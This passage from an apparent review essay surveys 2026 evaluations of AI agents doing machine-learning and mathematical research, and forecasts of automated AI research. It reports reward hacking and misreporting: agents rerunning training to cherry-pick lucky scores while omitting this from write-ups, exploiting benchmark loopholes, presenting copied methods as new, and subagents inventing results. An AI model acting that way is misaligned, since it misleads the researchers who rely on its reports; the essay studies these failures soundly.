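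The best models also went back to ideas they had rejected, and one late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. A simple hill-climber like autoresearch would have discarded both changes in such a pair.

None of this produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, all close to the existing literature, and that the better models mainly ran better experiments. It isn't sure whether the lack of novelty is a limit of the models or a result of the task, which rewards many small improvements. The gains come from tests on one small model and one set of validation data, and nobody has shown that they carry over to larger models.

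### Asking for a new method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks designed to reward new methods rather than tuning. In each task, the agent can change only one part of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser or the training objective. The agent sees the code for at least three human methods, including the strongest that the researchers could reproduce, and its own method has to work in at least three settings. A poor result in one setting drags down the whole score, so a method that works on only one dataset does badly.

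On average, the best human methods scored 42.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 with its first tested proposal and 36.0 after up to three tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9 and GPT-5.4 reached 27.8. Opus 4.6 beat the human average in two of the 12 research areas, including optimisation and theory, where it scored 50.1 against 41.3.

These averages understate what the agents could contribute to a project that keeps only improvements. Suppose an agent's new methods beat the best human ones on 35 of the 140 tasks and do badly on the rest. Its average would probably be below the human score, but a team that tested every proposal could keep the 35 better methods and discard the others. The agent's usefulness to such a team depends on how often it beats the best existing method, and by how much.

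Lyu and colleagues allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro more independent first proposals in one experiment and more rounds of testing in another. Both changes raised its best score on simpler tasks, but the score then levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, neither change was enough for it to match the strongest human method.

Most of what the agents called new combined parts of methods they had seen. Experts who read the submissions found few truly new components, and the agents usually gave no reason to expect those to help. When Lyu and colleagues asked for engineering improvements instead of new methods, the weaker models' scores rose, while those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same. So for the two strongest agents tested this way, inventing a method wasn't clearly harder than tuning one.

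Agents also had trouble choosing experiments. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues gave agents the option to replace two full-size tests with a larger number of small ones. Human researchers routinely do this because a full-size test can be very expensive. Only GPT-5.4 improved with this option, and most agents did worse than without it. The small tests gave them more scores, but they had to work out which of those scores were informative about full-size results.

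### Reducing measurable alignment failures

Agents have done better against people in alignment research, at least on problems with a clear score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (a different Chen from those cited earlier) described such a test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They proposed the training method and the data, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making the models less capable.

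The agents found a fix for all ten failures, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

Part of the agents' advantage may come from improving their methods through repeated testing. The comparison shows that ideas combined with this kind of search can beat good ideas alone, but if the human researchers had fewer chances to test and revise, it doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas.

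The best methods also worked on safety benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen and in Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model through a simulated adversarial conversation. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. The agents therefore probably hadn't just learned to satisfy particular benchmark questions. But all the benchmarks, including the unseen ones, cover failures that researchers already know how to measure, so the results don't show how the agents would deal with a failure that nobody has defined yet.

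In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Progress could still be scored, and the agents again outperformed human researchers. It matters less here than in MLS-Bench whether either set of methods was new, because a known technique that reduces deception is as useful as a new one.

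### How a score can rise without a better method

Selecting the best of many results selects for luck as well as quality. Among 100 equally good versions of a method, luck alone would put the top score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Running each version eight times and averaging the scores cuts this gap to about 0.9.

A more thorough solution is to use different data for searching and for choosing the winner. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) split the labelled data for each task into three parts. The agent trained models on 80% of it. A separate program scored each version on another 10% and reported only the score. After the search ended, that program used the last 10% to choose the final version. Neither the scoring nor the final choice used the test data.

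Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on 30 past machine-learning competitions. On average, it ranked above 81.5% of entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Earlier agents had tended to get worse during long searches, and researchers blamed overfitting, in which a method adapts too closely to the data used to score it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to noisy scoring. Some versions had scored highest because of a lucky split of the data, and others because a bug had inflated their scores. If they are right, much of the problem is easier to fix than it looked.

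Even accurate scores aren't enough if they cover too few settings. In two of the MLS-Bench experiments, Lyu and colleagues showed the system its scores for two settings and hid the third. One experiment evolved a population of programs, and the other retrained the model on its own results. In both, the visible scores held steady or rose while the hidden one fell. These visible scores were accurate, but the system was improving its results on those two settings rather than the method in general.

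Agents also raise their scores in ways unrelated to the intended task. When Lyu and colleagues removed their limit on model size, some agents submitted larger models, a few of which beat the best human methods. In Prime Intellect's earlier speedruns, models exploited how the statistical test counted samples. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw signs of similar behaviour when they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ResearchGym.

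Each of these loopholes can be fixed, for example with a size limit or a fixed number of runs. But someone usually has to notice the loophole first, and a longer search gives the agent more chances to find one. Prime Intellect had another language model check every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports, but Prime Intellect had already closed the loopholes that earlier models had used.

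### Open problems in mathematics

A proof checker can score mathematical proofs almost perfectly, and results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against the idea that models fail on novel problems in general. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some set of loops uses every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

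The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026 that he had found a Lean proof with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several Lean checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

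No solutions to these problems existed for a model to memorise, but the proofs may still have relied on known techniques. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In OMEGA's terms, that sounds more like a new combination than a wholly new method, although the distinction may not mean much at this level.

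A checker that works step by step also makes repeated sampling more effective on long arguments. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would write a correct 100-step proof in a single attempt only about 0.003% of the time. If a checker tested each step and the model got up to five independent tries at it, the model would complete the proof 99.9% of the time, using about 111 tries in total. The model would still need a good plan, because no number of tries will prove a false step. Alpöge supplied at least part of the plan for the Riemann proof.

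People still have to check that the file states the right theorem, as Yates notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). Rute (2025) also warned on a Lean discussion forum that an AI could exploit quirks of the language to make a proof look valid, or slip in contradictory assumptions before the theorem, though this had been rare. Using several checkers guards against a flaw in any one of them. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library also endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis.

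Among the famous problems AI has solved, the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as one that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that people had named this problem for decades beforehand as the one to watch. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

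None of this gives a success rate. Twelve solved problems would be 60% if people had tried the models on 20 problems, but 0.6% if they had tried 2,000, and failures rarely make the news. One exception is Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, which describes a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that still led a mathematician to a breakthrough. To measure the rate, researchers would have to run a model on every problem in a fixed list, such as the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions, and report every outcome and the number of attempts. They would also have to search the literature for each proof, because a problem can stay on such a list after someone has solved it.

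A low success rate would matter less in mathematics than in most research. If only 0.6% of attempts led to a proof, a checker could discard the rest without anyone reading them, and the failures would mainly use up computing time. In machine learning, each failed attempt may also take hours of training, and a failure that looks like a success can send later experiments in the wrong direction.

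## Open-ended research projects run by AI agents

Most research projects have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can confirm that a mathematical proof is complete. The researcher has to decide which idea to try, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up, and it takes an expert to judge the result. In 2026, two groups gave AI agents whole machine-learning projects and compared the results with human work on the same problems. In both comparisons, the agents' work fell far short of the human work.

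*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first test, InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI runs. The agent has to invent a new post-training method (a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text) that beats a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one processor running non-stop for about four months. A program could measure the gain, but people had to check whether the method was new and whether it had caused the gain.

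On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 gained nothing. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what the underlying model could do, although Fable 5 led Prime Intellect's speedrun.

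The second test, the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions and no score to improve. One question was whether researchers can break a model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known. Claude had six days for each question, with $3,000 in API credits to pay for its own use, processors for experiments and web access.

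The original authors gave the agent's personas paper a 2 and its TabPFN paper a 1 on a NeurIPS-style scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance.

### Having an idea and carrying it out

Both graders in the shadow evaluations found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. People stepped in only for a fault in the software that ran the agent and for logistics such as passwords. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

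A larger comparison is less favourable to the agents' ideas. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents the background to 152 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR and collected 456 attempts at parts of the research. The agents often failed to reach the key decisions that the human researchers had made. But two good research teams would also make different choices from the same starting point, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of failure than a rejection by experts.

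InnovationEval helps separate the idea from the execution, because some of the models had been exposed to the answer, a published method called SDPO. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned the method, but during the work it searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO and stopped after several negative experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

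Lack of a good idea therefore can't be the whole explanation. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good idea and a 20% chance of carrying it out well. It would succeed in 2% of projects. Giving it the idea would raise that to 20%, but most attempts would still fail. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym had the same difficulty when its testers supplied the main idea.

Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often current agents can execute a known idea. If agents succeeded one time in three, all three attempts would still fail about 30% of the time.

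### Choosing between ideas when results are noisy

Fable 5.1 treated its negative results as evidence against a method and gave up on it. Other researchers had already made the method work, so the results must have had another cause, such as a bug or badly chosen settings.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also dropped ideas too early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, discarded each within 14 hours, and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents tested their hypotheses on small, often synthetic or hand-picked datasets. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea each time, so the weak tests eliminated the most interesting ideas first.

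We can describe a small experiment by the same two rates as any other verifier. Suppose it detects a real effect 30% of the time (t = 0.3) and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none (f = 0.05). An agent that drops an idea after one negative result would discard 70% of the ideas that work. Running the experiment three times and keeping the idea if any run is positive would reduce that to 34%, but raise the false-accept rate to 14%. A larger experiment could improve both rates, and the agents had enough money left to run one.

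In InnovationEval, agents made the opposite mistake and kept results that were only lucky. Owen and Bye checked the submissions and found that, after progress stalled, both Sol and Fable 5 had repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best scores. This is best-of-n, with each training run as a sample and the benchmark score as the verifier. If the runs are all equally good, the highest score differs from the others only by luck.

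For example, suppose an existing method averages 60 points, repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a published improvement adds 4 points. An agent's new method adds nothing, but the agent reports its best run:

| Number of runs | Average best score | Apparent share of the published gain | Chance that the best run is at least 1 point above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 0% | 16% |
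| 5 | 61.2 | 29% | 58% |
| 10 | 61.5 | 38% | 82% |
| 20 | 61.9 | 47% | 97% |

The last column gives the values of the coverage formula for p = 0.16, but here each extra sample raises the chance of a false success. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in a training run, provide even more scores to choose from.

This advantage is easy to remove if someone knows about the reruns. Training the winning version again would give a score of 60 on average, and so would averaging all the runs. Another fix is to give the existing method the same number of runs and compare the two best scores.

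Readers of the two write-ups would have had trouble applying any of these fixes, because Sol's didn't mention the reruns and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. The models' working showed that both had recognised the reruns would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, meaning the models exploited the score instead of doing the task, but they leave open how far it was deliberate. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail as though they were new and useful, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

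Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. In a later run, Sol worked on the TabPFN question, recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. Sol behaved very differently in the two settings, which suggests that having a score to raise encourages this kind of cheating, though the two tasks differed in many other ways.

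### Judging the finished papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* that an automated reviewer can be badly misleading. In their project, ResearchArena, three coding agents carried out research on 13 computer science topics, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. The agents produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, gave the papers from Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), which cost $9 each, an average score of 5.45 out of 10. Its average for 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025 was about the same, at 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate.

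But the tool could barely tell accepted human papers from rejected ones. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. Part of the human gap exists because conferences base their decisions on those scores. Zhang and colleagues also read the tool's reviews and decided which ones amounted to an acceptance. They found that the tool accepted 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, t is 0.76 and f is 0.52. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so 41% of the papers the tool accepted would be good, compared with 32% of papers picked at random.

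Some of the worst faults were invisible in the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues had the three agents review every paper again with access to the code and logs, and the average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The researchers then checked the papers themselves:

| Fault | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
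| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little evidence for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't follow the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. An automated reviewer with access to the files could catch many instances of the first two faults, for example by checking reported numbers against the results file. Deciding how much evidence a question needs takes more judgement. Codex had the fewest false numbers, but it often called its work a pilot study and stopped there. Both automated reviewers gave papers credit for reporting negative results honestly, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not have counted as a strength.

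Both agents in the shadow evaluations also had access to the Stanford tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, and they gave its recommendations too much weight. Their own reviewer, a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, was stricter and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

The agent's reviewer also found many of the real faults. Both it and the expert who graded the personas paper complained that the traits looked hand-picked. The expert who graded the TabPFN paper objected that the paper had tried a few signals from inside the model and then claimed that no such signal could work. The reviewer had already pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish this.

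However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The test suggests that f is low for papers like these, but it does not measure t. Finding faults in a weak paper is also a different task from ranking promising ideas, at which the best model in TASTE barely beat chance.

### Revising after a bad review

The reviewer had found the main problems, but the agents didn't fix them. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until they could call the paper honest. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, noted that the agent replaced each hypothesis it gave up with a narrower and duller one. When its detectors failed, the TabPFN agent changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the approach was impossible.

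Part of the reason may be that the reviewer listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A caveat also takes seconds to write and technically answers the criticism, while a better dataset requires hours of new experiments that may fail. The best current models are very good at acting on exact feedback such as "delete 12 words", but "your traits are hand-picked" doesn't specify which experiment to run instead.

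The set-up may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure. A paper about a negative result was a natural way to meet that requirement. Even so, a human researcher in that position could have gone back much earlier and tried something else.

The agents had enough resources left to start again. The personas agent used just over a third of its API budget and the TabPFN agent about 41%. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Either agent could have given the question to a subagent that had no information about the failed approach, but they rarely used subagents this way.

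One fresh start might not have been enough, though. An agent with a 5% chance of producing a publishable paper would need 14 independent attempts for an even chance of producing one, and would then need a way to recognise it.

Agents leave resources unused on other kinds of task as well. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to work out an AI judge's hidden preferences by submitting instructions for writing text and seeing how the judge scored the results. Agents generally did better with more scores, but by default they didn't use everything available to them. Fable 5 did best when scores were scarce, but it didn't improve with the largest budget and ended up at about the level of Opus 4.6.

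Kirgis and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to one model by running the TabPFN project again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If the agent stopped early, the set-up sent it a new review and made it continue. Unlike the first agent, Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale. It did find a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between places, whereas the first agent had mostly used synthetic changes. But its experiments were still too small, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it made no new contribution.

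More computing power didn't help in ResearchArena either. Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the eight topics that need graphics processors, using much faster ones. Its average score from the reviewers with access to the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the design of the experiments is the bottleneck, which seems right for Codex. But Codex also had the least use for extra power, because it planned the fewest experiments, about six per project compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code. An agent with more ambitious plans might have gained more. All three agents also spent almost none of their time revising their work.

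### How much two papers can tell us

Two failures are a very small sample. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would fail on both projects a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have biased them. The study's core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and says so in the paper.

Bias is unlikely to explain grades as low as 1 and 2 out of 6. Some of the faults were also matters of fact. Both papers went over the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review, and the personas paper had no charts of its results in the main text.

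The comparison with human work is also harsh because it leaves out research teams that spent 3,000 GPU-hours on a new training method and found nothing. The human papers describe projects that succeeded well enough for someone to write them up, and SDPO is a method that worked. In effect, InnovationEval compares one or two attempts by an agent with the best of many attempts by people. A fairer test would give several human teams the same starting code, budget and deadline as the agent. Those teams might well fail too, though hopefully they would report the failure more accurately.

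### Better set-ups and newer models

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, summarise the shadow evaluations for a general audience. A reader replied that the study had tested Opus 4.8 together with OpenClaw, the software that ran it, so the software could have caused many of the failures, such as poor use of time and stopping too early. The objection is reasonable, given how much Schema improved the same models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. A bug in OpenClaw also reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, and each time the agent lost some of what it had been working with.

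The Codex run makes this explanation less likely, since most of the same failures appeared with different software and a different model. The run doesn't rule the explanation out, though, because Kirgis and colleagues spent less time tuning that set-up. They also asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up using logs from earlier trial runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake the research agents made with their experiments.

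Some set-ups target these weaknesses. *AutoResearch* (2026), separate from Karpathy's program of the same name, describes a system in which agents review each other's ideas and decide whether to continue, revise or stop an experiment. Its evaluation recorded five problems with the system, compared with 11 to 27 for other automated research systems. One of the system's ideas raised a score for matching images and text from 32.84 to 34.69. These results suggest that better organisation can make agents more reliable. But the higher score came on a task where progress could be scored, so it doesn't show that the system could have answered either of the shadow evaluation's questions.

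Models have also improved since the summer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted. That description is compatible with the results above, because an intern has a supervisor who chooses the question and notices when the work goes wrong.

The most recent evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. Hong graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

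On the research tasks, the newer models had trouble at each stage of the process:

| Stage | What Hong found in November 2026 | Similar failure in the earlier projects |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Models reused existing ideas | Sol's method in InnovationEval seems to copy earlier ones |
| Selecting | They struggled to pick out the key findings | Agents kept lucky runs and dropped ideas after weak tests |
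| Judging | They preferred their own output to better human work | Agents trusted the most lenient reviewer |
| Revising | They relied on their first attempts | Agents answered serious criticism with caveats |

The resemblance is approximate, because some of Epoch's tasks are unlike a machine-learning project, and two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor when analysing a data centre. A score of 82% also suggests work that a colleague could correct, which is very different from a strong rejection.

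The rate of improvement may matter more than any of these scores. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. But success was scored automatically, by the script's running time, and a person was in charge throughout, so the study covers the kind of work that agents already do well.

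There is no comparable trend for open-ended projects. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. But the newest models they tested had probably been trained on the answer, so Astra's higher score can't show how much better it had become at research. Every test of this kind has the same problem, because the paper it is based on eventually enters the training data. Evaluators could avoid this by running both old and new models on each new unpublished paper, with graders who don't know which model wrote which submission.

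## What this implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Nobody has yet measured a trend in how well AI agents handle open-ended projects, so forecasters mostly extrapolate scores that a program can compute. Their predicted dates depend on the assumption that progress on scored tasks carries over to the rest of AI research.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

Forecasters most often extend a past trend, as Epoch AI explains in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Some extend the growth in computing power and guess how much an automated researcher would need. Others extend METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. Clark's *Automating AI Research* gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026.

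Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues extended this trend in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder" and then automate AI research. Their estimate assumes that a model able to complete a scored 100-hour task could also manage 100 hours of research with no clear measure of success.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses many benchmarks to estimate an over 60% chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Scores have risen on two tests whose results a program can check. On CORE-Bench, where an agent reruns the code behind a published paper and answers questions about the output, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. On an Anthropic test of making a training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

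Other forecasters model a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. One such model, by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes*, simplifies the AI Futures model to eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. These models treat the work of AI systems as extra research labour. If agents can propose thousands of experiments but can't tell which are worth running, that labour is much less useful than its quantity suggests.

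Epoch AI proposes tracking how much of the research job AI automates. Its staff listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works alone). This makes it harder to overlook tasks that no benchmark covers. But the ratings are subjective, and an average can mislead. If AI automated 57 of 60 tasks, the other three might still limit how fast research goes.

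### The sceptical argument

The findings on sampling and self-verification suggest an argument that these forecasts are too optimistic:

1. AI research consists largely of unfamiliar problems.
2. Sampling and self-verification work much less well on unfamiliar problems.
3. Forecasts rely on tasks where these methods work well.
4. Forecasts therefore predict automated AI research too early.

Clark would reject the claim that most of the work is unfamiliar. New ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. Most progress comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Recombining known ideas can also achieve a lot, as it did in Prime Intellect's speedrun. This is a good objection to the word "largely", but the argument holds even if only one unavoidable step is unfamiliar.

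The claim that repeated sampling and self-verification work less well on unfamiliar tasks is weaker than it looks, because few experiments have separated unfamiliarity from difficulty. Models have also helped prove new theorems and learned games without being told the rules. The failures in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations have more to do with the lack of an easy, reliable check than with unfamiliarity. The argument is stronger if we replace "unfamiliar" with "hard to check" throughout.

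The evidence on how well models judge research ideas is mixed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. On TASTE, where researchers' opinions determined which idea was better, the best model barely beat chance. Models may therefore judge ideas better than their TASTE results suggest when the outcome is measurable.

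The claim that forecasts rely on easily scored tasks is mostly right. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, with little on generating and prioritising ideas. Test results can also overstate how useful the work is. METR found that when recent agents' code changes passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers would still have rejected about half of them.

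There is also some evidence that recent gains don't automatically carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its researchers suggest that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this set-up. WeirdML tasks are scored, so the result is a reason to doubt that gains transfer even between kinds of scored work.

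### A constant gap or a growing one

Even if AI is much worse at work that is hard to check, the effect on a forecast could be small if it improves at that work as fast as at other work. Suppose the time horizon on scored tasks is 12 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in 15 months. If the horizon on open-ended work is a tenth as long but doubles equally fast, it would reach a working month 13 months later. If the horizon on open-ended work instead doubles once a year, it would take about seven years to get there.

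Both versions of the open-ended horizon start at 1.2 hours, so a single measurement can't distinguish them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, which would favour the longer delay. But the evidence on open-ended projects comes from a handful of tests in one year, which is too little to establish a growth rate.

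The sceptical argument is a reason to add time to a forecast that ignores the gap, but we can't tell from it how much to add. A forecast that already allows for the gap may not be too early.

### What it costs to find a good idea

A simple model shows why judging ideas matters so much. Suppose 1% of an agent's ideas are good (p = 0.01). A judge chooses which ones to test, and a full experiment then settles whether each works. The number of full experiments per real success is

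(pt + (1 − p)f) / (pt)

This is 1 divided by the share of accepted ideas that are good. In the table, the judge accepts 90% of good ideas (t = 0.9). One unit of cost is the cost of writing and judging one idea, and a full experiment costs 20 units.

| False-accept rate (f) | Full experiments per success | Total cost | Total cost if ideas become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 241 | 141 |
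| 0.15 | 17.5 | 461 | 361 |
| 0.9 (chance) | 100 | 2,111 | 2,011 |

Each success takes 111 ideas with every judge, because 1% of ideas are good and the judge keeps 90% of the good ones. Making ideas ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 41% with the best judge, but by only 5% with a judge that does no better than chance. An agent that produces ideas at almost no cost speeds up research very little if someone has to test nearly all of them.

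A better judge also substitutes for more computing power. Cutting f from 0.15 to 0.05 lets a lab find 2.7 times as many good ideas with the same number of full experiments. The ability to judge ideas well is what researchers usually mean by research taste, and it could matter more to a forecast than how fast agents write code.

The model overstates the reliability of the full experiment, which in practice is a noisy verifier with its own false positives. It also counts every success equally, whatever its size, though one idea as important as the transformer could make up for thousands of failed experiments.

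### When small experiments solve the problem

Researchers rarely go straight from an idea to a full experiment. Suppose 1% of ideas are good and researchers can't tell which, but they can run a pilot that costs 2% as much as a full experiment. If the pilot detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones, each success takes an average of 125 pilots and 7.2 full experiments. The total cost equals that of 9.7 full experiments, compared with 100 without pilots. A pilot this good would largely make up for the researchers' inability to judge ideas.

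This is the best reply to the sceptic because it checks results against the world instead of relying on the model to verify them. Training loss (prediction error) is especially useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. An agent working on pretraining therefore has a number to improve and some basis for extrapolating it.

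Small pilots can also give misleading results. Suppose a pilot passes 20% of bad ideas, because many help small models but not large ones, and only 30% of good ideas, because some work only at scale. Each success then takes 333 pilots and 67 full experiments, which together are equivalent to about 74 full experiments. Repeating the pilots would reduce noise but wouldn't screen out ideas that work only on small models.

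An idea that works only at large scale will fail a small pilot. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress comes from such ideas, in which case automated research would slow down whenever computing power stopped growing.

Results so far are mixed on whether agents' small-scale findings hold at larger scale. The agents that reduced deception and sycophancy found fixes that also worked on larger models. In another Anthropic project, according to Clark, agents beat a human baseline at small scale, but their techniques didn't yet work on a production model.

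Pretraining loss also doesn't measure everything that labs want to improve. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so an agent that optimised only pretraining loss would have missed that gain.

### Leaving the choice to people

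People can also select which ideas to test. Suppose a researcher has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 and needs half an hour to judge an idea. Reading all 111 ideas for each success would take about 56 hours. If a mediocre model with t = 0.9 and f = 0.15 screens the ideas first, then for each success the researcher reads about 19 ideas, which takes about 10 hours, and the lab runs two full experiments.

A mediocre model is therefore very useful when its errors differ from the researcher's, but less useful the more errors they share. Researchers may also judge worse than this, since TASTE's own researchers barely agreed with one another at first.

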